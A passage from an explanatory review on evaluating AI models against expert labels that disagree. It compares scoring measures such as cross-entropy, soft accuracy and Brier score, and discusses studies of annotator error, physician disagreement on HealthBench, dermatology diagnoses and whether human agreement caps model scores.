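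Plank still considers a single answer reasonable where people largely agree, such as on whether a picture contains a bird, and counts labels caused by inattention as errors. Plank cites a study of sentence pairs that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. Someone chose the sources, the categories and the raters, and other choices would have produced a different key. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. When they grouped the same pixels into five broader types, a new model reached 92%. Which key is better depends on what it is used for, such as choosing a landing site for a rover. Högberg and colleagues want developers to build several keys for the same problem,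 score models on each and report the conditions under which each applies.

Not all of their examples support the idea that several answers can be right. A well-known mushroom dataset labels every species of "unknown edibility" as "poisonous" and no longer shows which species those were. The compilers' choice to do this may have affected many published results. But each of those mushrooms is either safe to eat or not, so the missing fact calls for a probability, as under the second view. Several answers should count as right only when the question would stay open even if all the facts were known.

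### The spread as the target, or a set of acceptable answers

People who hold the fourth view make two claims, which require different scoring methods. The first is that a model should reproduce the spread of expert answers. For the photograph that split dermatologists 60–40 between eczema and psoriasis, it should report those shares. The second is that each item has a set of acceptable answers, and a model should get credit for giving any of them.

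The claims can lead to opposite judgments of the same model. A model that assigns all its probability to psoriasis gets full credit if psoriasis is in the acceptable set, but it scores poorly if the target is the 60–40 spread.

### Measuring the distance between two spreads

To score a model against the spread of expert answers, evaluators need the model's probability for each possible answer. They can read these probabilities from the model directly, or run it several times and count how often it gives each answer. Let P(k) be the share of experts who gave answer k, and Q(k) the model's probability for k.

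*Cross-entropy* is −Σ P(k) log Q(k), where Σ sums over all the answers. It is high when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many experts chose.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* first averages the two spreads, M(k) = (P(k) + Q(k))/2, and then measures how far each lies from that average:

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log[Q(k)/M(k)]

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads with no answer in common.

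*Soft accuracy* is the overlap between the spreads P and Q, calculated as Σ min(P(k), Q(k)). According to Kang and Mussmann's *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), Kurniawan and colleagues proposed it in 2025.

Here are the scores of two models on an item where 60% of the experts chose one answer and 40% the other:

| Measure | Model says 1.0 / 0.0 | Model says 0.6 / 0.4 |
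|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (higher is better) | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, base 2 (lower is better) | infinite | 0.97 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0 |
| Soft accuracy (higher is better) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Both models have the same ordinary accuracy because both rank the majority label first. The second model does better on the other three measures, though by very different margins. Cross-entropy is infinite for the first model because it assigned zero probability to an answer that some experts chose. One such item would make the average for a whole benchmark infinite, so evaluators usually set a minimum probability. If the first model had assigned probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, its cross-entropy would have been 2.67.

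Even a perfect match has a cross-entropy of 0.97 here, because the minimum depends on how much the experts disagree. Cross-entropy is therefore higher for every model on a benchmark with many disputed items. Subtracting the minimum gives another common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 for a perfect match.

These measures can also rank models in the opposite order from ordinary accuracy. A model that assigned 0.45 to the majority label and 0.55 to the minority label would get an ordinary accuracy of 0, because it favored the minority label. Its soft accuracy would be 0.85, compared with 0.6 for the model that was certain of the majority label.

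### The first large panels

Measures of this kind need many labels per item, and two datasets made them practical. For CIFAR-10H (2019), Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 labels for each photograph in CIFAR-10's test set. They used cross-entropy to compare models with the spread of human answers, and found that models trained on these spreads performed better on unfamiliar images. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels per sentence pair, which showed that many three-to-two majorities were unstable. They also used Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far models' probabilities were from the spread of human answers.

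Some of the benefit that researchers credited to such spreads may have come from better majority labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out that collecting more labels can also change the most popular answer. They collected about six new sets of judgments per image for samples from two collections of digits. In MNIST, a collection of real handwriting, the top answer changed for about 3% of the images. They then trained some models on the new majority labels and others on the full spreads. The spreads still improved accuracy a little, but their main benefit was to bring the models' probabilities closer to people's on difficult images.

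The other collection contained artificial digits, and a model had supplied a spread of labels for each. People's top answer differed from the model's label for about a third of these images, so a model's spread is evidently a poor substitute for asking people.

### Tests with TikTok posts and photographs

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) scored models differently on clear and disputed questions. Human raters had answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed around the 2024 state election in Saxony. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.74 on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony. Ruiz and colleagues scored the models against the majority label on these two questions. Alpha was 0.55 or lower for the other three, which asked whether the post was intolerant, meant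 mainly to amuse or provoke, or meant to encourage reflection.

Each model answered the disputed questions five times. The main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the model's share of "yes" answers and the raters' share, so lower is better. A model that answers "yes" all five times to a question where 60% of raters said yes scores (1.0 − 0.6)², or 0.16, on that question.

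| Model | Intolerant | Amusing | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The B figures are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that large models do best where people agree, while medium-sized ones often reflect disagreement better. They suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident. The advantage of medium-sized models is clear for intolerance, where the medium-sized model does best in both families. But the largest Qwen model was the best of its family on the other two questions, and with 300 posts and no error margins, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

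The scores are also poor in absolute terms. Answering "50%" for every post would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, because no share of raters is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. All six models scored worse than 0.25 on the question about amusement.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) examines whether seeing a picture settles disagreements about a text. The study used 225 sentence pairs from SNLI, in which the first sentence of each pair is a photograph's caption. Five people gave each pair one of the three usual labels, and later did the same with the photograph in place of the caption. They also explained each answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

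The photograph reduced disagreement on 63 items but increased it on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that missing information was not the only cause of the disagreement. A photograph can settle a question that the caption leaves open, but it also contains details that people read differently. Raters were fairly confident even on items that split three to two, averaging about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items. This is good evidence for the fourth view, since people who were guessing should have been less sure. In 157 of the 850 pairs of explanations compared, a person kept the same label but changed the reason for it.

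Riedler and colleagues then tested 13 openly available models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They report the *total variation distance* between each model's spread and the raters', which is 1 minus soft accuracy. The table converts this distance to soft accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, caption | Accuracy, photograph | Soft accuracy, caption | Soft accuracy, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
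| Qwen3-VL 8B | 91% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 91% | 55% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Molmo 2 8B | 89% | 62% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 45% | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Judging by how often the raters split in each way, a model that gave each of the three answers a probability of one-third on every item would have a soft accuracy of 0.48 for captions and 0.50 for photographs. All 13 models clearly beat this baseline on captions. On photographs, the best model reached only 0.61, and Gemma 3 4B scored below the baseline.

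Soft accuracy does not show why a model fell short. When most raters thought that the photograph contradicted the sentence, the models gave that answer only 4% to 42% of the time. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from ordinary mistakes, including on photographs that everyone found clear. A more direct test is to compare a model's uncertainty with the raters' disagreement on the same items. The two were weakly related, with a typical correlation of 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs.

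### Giving credit for any acceptable answer

The other claim, that an item has a set of acceptable answers, has its own scoring rules, and some of them are old. VQA, with its ten human answers per question, uses the rule

credit = min(n/3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave the model's answer. If five people call a sofa brown, three tan and two beige, a model earns full credit for "brown" or "tan" and two-thirds of a point for "beige". The official scoring program applies the rule to each group of nine people that can be made from the ten and averages the results, so three matches actually earn 0.9.

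This scoring method is sensible for open questions, where people often use different words for the same thing, but it gives much too much credit on yes-or-no questions. If six people say yes and four say no, both answers earn full credit, so the question can't distinguish a good model from one that guesses at random.

Medical schools use a stricter rule in the *script concordance test*, which examines how students reason when the evidence is incomplete. The student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then receives a new piece of information, such as a test result. On a scale from −2 to +2, the student says how much less or more likely the diagnosis has become. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and

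credit = number of experts who chose the student's answer / number who chose the most popular answer

Suppose six of ten experts answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. Here is what each answer would earn under four scoring rules:

| Answer | Experts | Majority label | VQA rule (simple form) | Script concordance | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| +2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
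| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

Dividing by the most popular answer's votes lets a test-taker reach 100%, which is impossible if the credit is the share of experts who gave the answer. But another expert who answered like the panel would average only 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. A language model that always gave the panel's most popular answer would outscore the experts even if it reasoned no better than they do.

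The rule also gives partial credit for any answer that anyone on the panel chose, even by mistake. The lone expert who answered 0 may have misread the test result, and the scoring can't detect such a mistake.

### How a forced choice hides what raters accept

All these rules infer the acceptable answers from votes, and each voter could pick only one, so someone who found two answers reasonable had to leave one out. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forcing raters to pick one answer can lead developers to choose the wrong AI judge. They propose asking raters for a *response set*, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable.

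Suppose raters decide whether a comment is toxic. Let a be the share who would accept only "toxic" and b the share who would accept either answer. Let f be the chance that someone who accepts both picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Then

share who pick "toxic" = a + f × b

share who accept "toxic" = a + b

Votes show how many raters pick each answer, but not how many find it acceptable. Suppose 40% pick "toxic". The other 60% might all reject that answer, or they might accept both answers and happen to have picked "not toxic". The share who find "toxic" acceptable is 40% in the first case and 100% in the second.

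The paper's earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives the general version as O = F(Eθ). Here θ lists the shares of raters who hold each response set, the matrix E adds slips of attention, F describes how people choose from their sets, and O lists the resulting votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without slips, one cannot recover θ from O unless the form has an option for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe, both are reasonable" would be enough.

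People and AI judges may also choose differently from the same set of acceptable answers, and that can reverse a comparison. In this example, people who accept both answers pick "toxic" 10% of the time, while judge A picks it 90%.

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts both | Accepts only "not toxic" | Picks "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 34% | 70% |
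| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 66% | 70% |
| Judge B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Judge A holds exactly the same views as the people, and judge B never considers the comment toxic. But the people's majority label is "not toxic", so only judge B gets the point. If a website removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, judge A makes the right decision and judge B makes the wrong one.

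Guerdan and colleagues also prove that two measures can always give contradictory rankings of some pair of judges unless a better score on one guarantees a better score on the other. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

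A comparison of five judges by Guerdan and colleagues shows how much can depend on an assumption. They used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They had only forced-choice ratings, so they introduced a parameter β, the chance that a rater who did not pick "toxic" would still have accepted it. They then measured how often each judge would make the same decision as the raters about removing a comment.

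| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 agrees with the majority label more often in every row, but from β = 0.3 Mistral Small's decisions match people's more often. Mistral Small's results are less impressive than they look, because a judge that treats every comment as toxic would be expected to produce them as a higher β moves more comments over the threshold for removal. To argue that a β of 0.3 is plausible, Guerdan and colleagues asked the judges for response sets. The resulting values ranged from 0.04 to 0.44, but they describe AI models, not people. The later experiments on 11 tasks are much better evidence that the problem is common.

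Asking for response sets can introduce another error. Pavlovic and colleagues cite survey research showing that people who see "select all that apply" tend to tick the first plausible option and give the rest little thought. A separate yes-or-no question about each option makes people consider every one. In their own digit study, they built response sets by asking "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. This is manageable for ten digits but not for the 419 conditions in Google's dermatology data.

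### Copied mistakes and the quality of decisions

The spread of expert answers includes mistakes as well as defensible differences. On first reading, only one of the panel's three members saw the invasive cancer in the breast biopsy. If those readings were the target, a model that was certain of the cancer would have a soft accuracy of 0.33, while one that gave the cancer a probability of one-third would score a perfect 1.0. Plank accepts that researchers need to separate errors from real variation and says they have largely neglected to do so. The later dataset VariErr is meant for this task. Until someone separates the two for a given benchmark, a high score means only that the model's answers resemble the raters' answers.

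The share of experts who vote for an answer is also different from the chance that it is true. If every dermatologist believes a rash is 60% likely to be eczema and has to name one disease, all of them will name eczema. Eczema then gets 100% of the votes, and a model that reports the experts' 60% belief has a soft accuracy of only 0.6. Asking experts for probabilities avoids this problem, though Pavlovic and colleagues cite evidence that people are bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty.

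Kang and Mussmann object that measures like soft accuracy test calibration (whether the model's probabilities match people's) rather than the quality of its decisions. The two can conflict. Suppose a model must give one answer on the 60–40 item. If it reproduces the experts' split by choosing the majority's answer at random 60% of the time and the minority's 40%, it will match a randomly chosen expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the majority's answer will match 60% of the time.

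Kang and Mussmann would keep the majority label and make mistakes on clear items cost more. For a yes-or-no item, the cost of a wrong answer is the size of

Δ = log[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)]

and the *normalized excess cost* is the total cost of the model's mistakes divided by the total cost of getting every item wrong. With natural logarithms, a mistake on an item with ten votes to none costs 2.40, and one on a six-to-four item costs 0.34, about a seventh as much. On a collection of online comments, a simple classifier got 5.3% of the items wrong, but its excess cost was only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that people also disputed. For photographs of injured turkeys, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%.

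This works well for moderating comments, where either decision about a borderline remark does little harm. It works poorly in medicine if the votes alone set the penalty for an error. When six of ten dermatologists call a growth harmless and four suspect melanoma, the formula gives a missed melanoma only a small penalty, even though the mistake could kill the patient. The formula can use penalties that also reflect the consequences of an error, but somebody has to supply them.

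Small panels make every measure of a spread less reliable. Suppose 60% of all experts would choose an answer, and a model assigns it a probability of exactly 0.6. If only five experts label each item, their votes will often split four to one or two to three, and the model's average soft accuracy will be 0.83 instead of 1.0. With 100 experts, it would be about 0.96. Riedler and colleagues, who had five raters per item, acknowledge that more raters would have given a steadier estimate.

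With a small panel, soft accuracy can even favor an overconfident model. If the true share is 90% and we again ask five experts, a model that correctly predicts 0.9 has an average soft accuracy of 0.88, while one that predicts 1.0 gets 0.90, because five experts are unanimous more often than not. The Brier score, where lower is better, avoids this problem. Sampling five experts adds an average of 0.9 × 0.1/5, or 0.018, to both models' scores. The first model therefore gets 0.018 and the second 0.028, so the accurate model still scores better. This makes the Brier score a better choice than soft accuracy for comparing models when each item has only a handful of labels.

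## Is a disagreement a mistake or a defensible difference?

Whether a scoring method is fair depends on why the experts disagreed. Correcting the answer key works best if most disagreements are mistakes, and scoring against several answers if most are defensible. Estimating a hidden truth suits cases that have one true answer but too little evidence to be sure of it.

Votes alone cannot show whether a disagreement reflects a mistake or a defensible difference, and even the specialists who re-examined Humanity's Last Exam left 689 items uncertain. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by asking raters for their reasons, tracing disagreement to its sources statistically, and comparing experts' answers with outside evidence.

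### Asking raters to defend their labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters label 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI on which earlier raters had disagreed. The raters were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They could give a pair more than one of the usual labels ("follows", "contradicts" or "neither"), and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, 1,933 explanations in all.

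At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, without the writers' names, and made 7,732 judgments about whether an explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

Some errors were obvious. In one pair, the first sentence says that "they" made little effort to convert people in Asia, "despite the Jesuit presence", and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One rater decided that the second follows from the first because both suggest "that the speaker does not understand". That reason has nothing to do with the sentences, and all four people rejected it, including the rater who wrote it.

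Another pair is harder to judge. Its text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and its claim is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents, then rejected that reasoning in the second round. Two of the other three raters accepted the reasoning. The label is an error under the rule that Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose, but it would have counted as valid if they had gone by the other raters' opinions.

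The raters gave 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors by the self-judgment rule. If a label instead needs an explanation that at least two of the other three raters accept, 236 labels (26.9%) count as errors. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 of the pairs. Because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 pairs, that figure presumably includes pairs where a rater rejected one explanation but the label still counted as valid because of another.

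After the errors were removed, the pairs still had an average of 1.50 labels each, down from 1.76. If every pair kept at least one label, mistakes account for about a third of the labels beyond one per pair (129 of 378). These pairs came from a set chosen for disagreement, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary items.

Unpopular labels were also more often defensible than wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 raters had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. Deleting all 100 would have removed 65 defensible labels.

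The method depends on people recognising their own mistakes, and they may not. In the Jesuit example, two raters wrote that the Jesuits had made little effort, although the sentence seems to be about another group. All four people approved both explanations.

It is also slow, taking each rater about 41 hours for 500 pairs. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried using four open language models to write and check the explanations. The models produced reasons for almost every possible label, and they approved most explanations that they saw one at a time. They gave lower scores when they saw the competing explanations together. Llama 70B's average approval score, for instance, fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Because a fluent writer can find a reason for nearly any label, an explanation is weak evidence until someone has compared it with the alternatives.

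### One shared truth or several personal ones

Chew and colleagues used the same judgments to examine whether the four raters were trying to measure one truth, with some error, or had different truths of their own. For one shared truth, they write a rater's tendency to give the correct label as

Y* = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j stands for the truth about item j, β_j for the item's difficulty, ρ_i for rater i's lasting habits, and σ_ijt for passing noise on occasion t. An S-shaped function turns the total into a probability. To allow for personal truths, they replace μ_j with

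μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where δ_ij is a lasting difference in how rater i understands item j. If two people have different thresholds for calling a remark offensive, that difference belongs in δ. If one of them usually misses sarcasm, that belongs in ρ. The two are hard to separate using labels alone, because both make a person differ from others in a consistent way.

The diagnostic therefore uses the second-round judgments. It models the chance that judge k approves the label and explanation that rater i gave for item j:

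log-odds of approval = α + rater effect + judge effect + item effect + rater–judge effect

The last term is positive if a judge tends to approve a particular rater's reasoning more than the other terms predict. If there is one shared truth, the item effects should vary far more than the other effects, because some items confuse everyone. If the truth differs from person to person, the rater and rater–judge effects should vary more than the item effects, because some people consistently understand each other and others do not.

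The standard deviations below are from Chew and colleagues. The last column shows them converted to approval rates, starting from the study's typical approval odds of 9.57 to 1, or about 91%.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Approval rate, one standard deviation below and above average |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.97 | 78% and 96% |
| Judge | 1.08 | 76% and 97% |
| Rater who gave the label | 0.13 | 89% and 92% |
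| Rater–judge pair | 0.48 | 86% and 94% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having personal truths than a single shared one, but this is less clear by their own criterion. The rater and rater–judge effects make up only about a tenth of the total variance, while item effects make up 40%. About half comes from the judges, and a strict judge may believe the same answer as a lenient one but demand a better explanation for it. In four of the 16 rater–judge pairs, a person judged their own work, so some of the rater–judge effect could come from a habit of approving one's own explanations.

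Evidence from Chew and colleagues has a similar problem. When they defined an error as a departure from the best-supported label, the odds of an error were 9.05 times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. When they defined it as a label that the rater later rejected, the odds on ambiguous items were 0.68 times those on other items. The contrast suggests that people stand by their own readings where others disagree, but some of it follows from the definition of ambiguity. An item counted as ambiguous if at least two different labels had each won someone's approval, so raters who approved their own labels helped to make the item ambiguous.

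The evidence for passing noise is even weaker, because the two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of scoring the same original label, not labels from two different days.

There is better evidence that the four raters had lasting habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to guess which rater had written a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single example, against 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples. Its accuracy partly reflects writing style, since one rater wrote longer explanations than the others. But the raters also used the labels differently, with one choosing "neither" more often than the rest.

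Raters can make the same mistake consistently over time. Chew and colleagues point out that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples. They call their result, which comes from four people and one task, "evidence toward, not a proof of" valid variation. An evaluator could use the diagnostic to decide whether a benchmark needs several answers per item, but not to decide which answers are right.

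### Tracing physicians' disagreement to its source

Borgohain and Mariathas studied many more experts using data from HealthBench, in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgment as 1 if the physician thought the answer met the criterion and 0 if not, then divided the variance of these labels among three sources:

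label = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance and differences between the rubric's 34 criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. The physician share was small because most physicians were about equally strict. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would have a pass rate only about 7 percentage points higher.

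The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between cases that they agreed on, such as one chatbot answer being good and another bad, because the equation has no term for the case itself. A rough calculation separates the two. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. About 60% of the total variance therefore comes from physicians differing over the same case, and almost none of that reflects some physicians being stricter overall. A little over 20% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agreed on.

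The largest part of the disagreement is still about particular cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of it. The criterion being applied accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No medical specialty stood out clearly from the others, and a program that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

Missing information was one of the few factors that made a clear difference. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the health questions as involving *reducible* uncertainty, which comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, or *irreducible* uncertainty, which comes from questions that medicine has not settled.

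| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They are 0.39 (0.28/0.72) with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) without any, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55. In a separate set of tags, physicians also disagreed more often on cases with too little context (35.3%) than on those with enough (25.8%).

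These results suggest that benchmark builders could prevent some disagreement by writing fuller questions, but nobody added the missing details and asked the physicians to grade again. Part of the effect of missing information may also come from the criteria. Physicians disagreed most, on 30% of cases, over criteria about asking for more context, which may come up more often when context is missing. The uncertainty tags also explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The results do not show that doctors agree about unsettled medical questions. The physicians were judging whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion, and two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should admit uncertainty.

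The number of graders limits the conclusions further. The median was two per case, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two, so nearly every disagreement is a one-to-one tie with no majority or minority. An overall disagreement rate of 22.5% could arise in very different ways:

- On every case, 87% of physicians would give one answer and 13% the other, so two random physicians would differ 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 22.5%, of the time. Occasional slips could produce this pattern.
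- On 45% of cases, physicians are evenly divided, and on the rest they all agree. Two random physicians would then differ on half of the divided cases, which is again 22.5% of the total. Nearly half of the benchmark would be truly disputed.

With two graders per case, an evaluator cannot tell whether a disagreement is a mistake or a defensible difference. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how many of the ties would disappear if the same people graded again. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within individual graders could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance, but they base this on pathologists who reread breast biopsies.

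### Comparing experts with tissue samples

An outside standard can show that an answer is wrong even when most experts gave it. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) used such a standard in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* to study skin growths photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface.

Researchers trained five kinds of neural network and tested each image only on networks that had not been trained on it. All five misdiagnosed the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, all five would have misdiagnosed about three of the same images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then read 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that all the networks had diagnosed correctly. The dermatologists did not see the recorded diagnoses.

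| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a usable majority diagnosis | 152 | 74 |
| Majority diagnosis matched the record | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Cohen's kappa, majority against the record | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |

On the difficult images, assigning the same mix of diagnoses at random would have matched the record 23.1% of the time. The actual match rate was 29.6%, so kappa is (0.296 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231), or 0.08, which is barely better than chance. Most dermatologists called 18 of the 58 melanomas harmless moles, and the majority recognised none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer.

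The comparison depends on the accuracy of the recorded diagnoses, and choosing images that every network gets "wrong" tends to collect faulty labels. Cino and colleagues therefore tried to find out where the labels came from. They could do so for only one source collection, HAM10000, which supplied 254 of the 823 difficult images. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those diagnoses. For the other 569 images, they rely on the collections' reports of confirming a high proportion of their diagnoses in the same way. Faulty labels are thus unlikely to explain most of the result, though they could explain some of it.

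The control images were unusually easy for the networks, so the gap between the two groups is wider than it would be between difficult images and ordinary ones.

The dermatologists' wrong answers were mistakes about the patient, but not necessarily careless readings of the photograph. The six doctors agreed less on the difficult images, and they found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. Some of the other growths may look like a different disease. A majority vote would have put the wrong diagnosis in the answer key for about 70% of the difficult images. These results support the second view's assumption that there is a hidden truth, but they also show that the votes can reveal little about it.

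Tissue diagnoses also depend on expert judgment. Eight specialists examined tissue from 792 suspected melanomas in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025). All eight agreed on 53.5% of the cases, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet grown into deeper skin.

The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital pathologist's in 118 cases (14.9%). In 11 of these, all eight specialists independently gave the same diagnosis, so a mistake at the hospital is the most likely explanation. For 72 of the 792 growths, fewer than five specialists agreed on any one diagnosis, and the most experienced specialist decided. If a benchmark treats those 72 labels as facts proven by biopsy, its users won't see that pathologists disagreed about them.

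### What would settle a particular case

Asking an expert to label the same item again, after enough time to forget it, can reveal random variation in their answers. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites a study in which 187 pathologists diagnosing moles and melanomas agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 67% of the time and with each other 55% of the time. If a dissenting expert joins the majority on a second reading, the first answer was probably a slip or a close call. If the expert gives the same answer again, the disagreement is lasting, though the answer may still be a mistake.

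An evaluator can test whether the experts lacked information by giving them the patient's history, a sharper image or another stain and asking them again. Haggenmüller and colleagues found a hint of how much this might help. At one hospital, pathologists often received findings from a special microscope used before surgery, routinely used extra stains on suspicious growths, and needed a second pathologist to confirm every melanoma. Their diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at five other hospitals. The hospitals may have had different patients, and the second pathologist may have helped as much as the extra information, so only an experiment could measure the effect of context alone.

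A later outcome can sometimes show who was right. If a growth that one pathologist called harmless spreads to other organs, that diagnosis was wrong. But surgeons usually remove suspicious growths, so a patient who stays well may have had a harmless mole or a melanoma removed in time. Many benchmark items, such as whether one sentence follows from another, have no later outcome to check. If experts give the same answers on a second reading, have all the information that could help, and no outcome could prove either side wrong, benchmark designers have good reason to accept both answers.

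## Does expert disagreement cap the score an AI system can earn?

Many researchers treat agreement between human raters as an upper limit on an AI system's score, whatever the reason for the disagreement. On this view, if two radiologists agree on only 70% of X-rays, no system could agree with either of them more often than that. A team that believes this may stop improving a system once it reaches the supposed limit, or pay experts to label a new benchmark when the old one is still useful.

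### The claim and the evidence against it

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between human raters caps a system's score. They quote six papers on language processing that state it, but neither they nor a professional literature search service found an original source or any evidence for it. They found 20 systems, reported in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between human raters. The tasks included recognising medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in trial testimony.

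Some of these comparisons are imprecise because researchers often compare a system's F1 with the raters' kappa, which subtracts chance agreement and so tends to be lower. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the two measures are nearly equal when raters mark phrases in a long text, because chance agreement is close to zero.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) avoided the problem in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* by simulating raters and scoring both the raters and the model with the same measure. Each simulated item had a number x, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and each of two raters answered "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Both raters labeled the same 100 test items, and each labeled half of the 1,000 items used to train a simple statistical model. Over 100 runs, the raters had an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, and the model had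 0.67 against the raters.

The model matched the raters more often than they matched each other because it always gave the more likely answer. When x is 1, each rater says "yes" 73% of the time, so a model that always says "yes" matches each of them 73% of the time. The two raters match each other only if both say "yes" (0.73 × 0.73) or both say "no" (0.27 × 0.27), which adds up to 61%.

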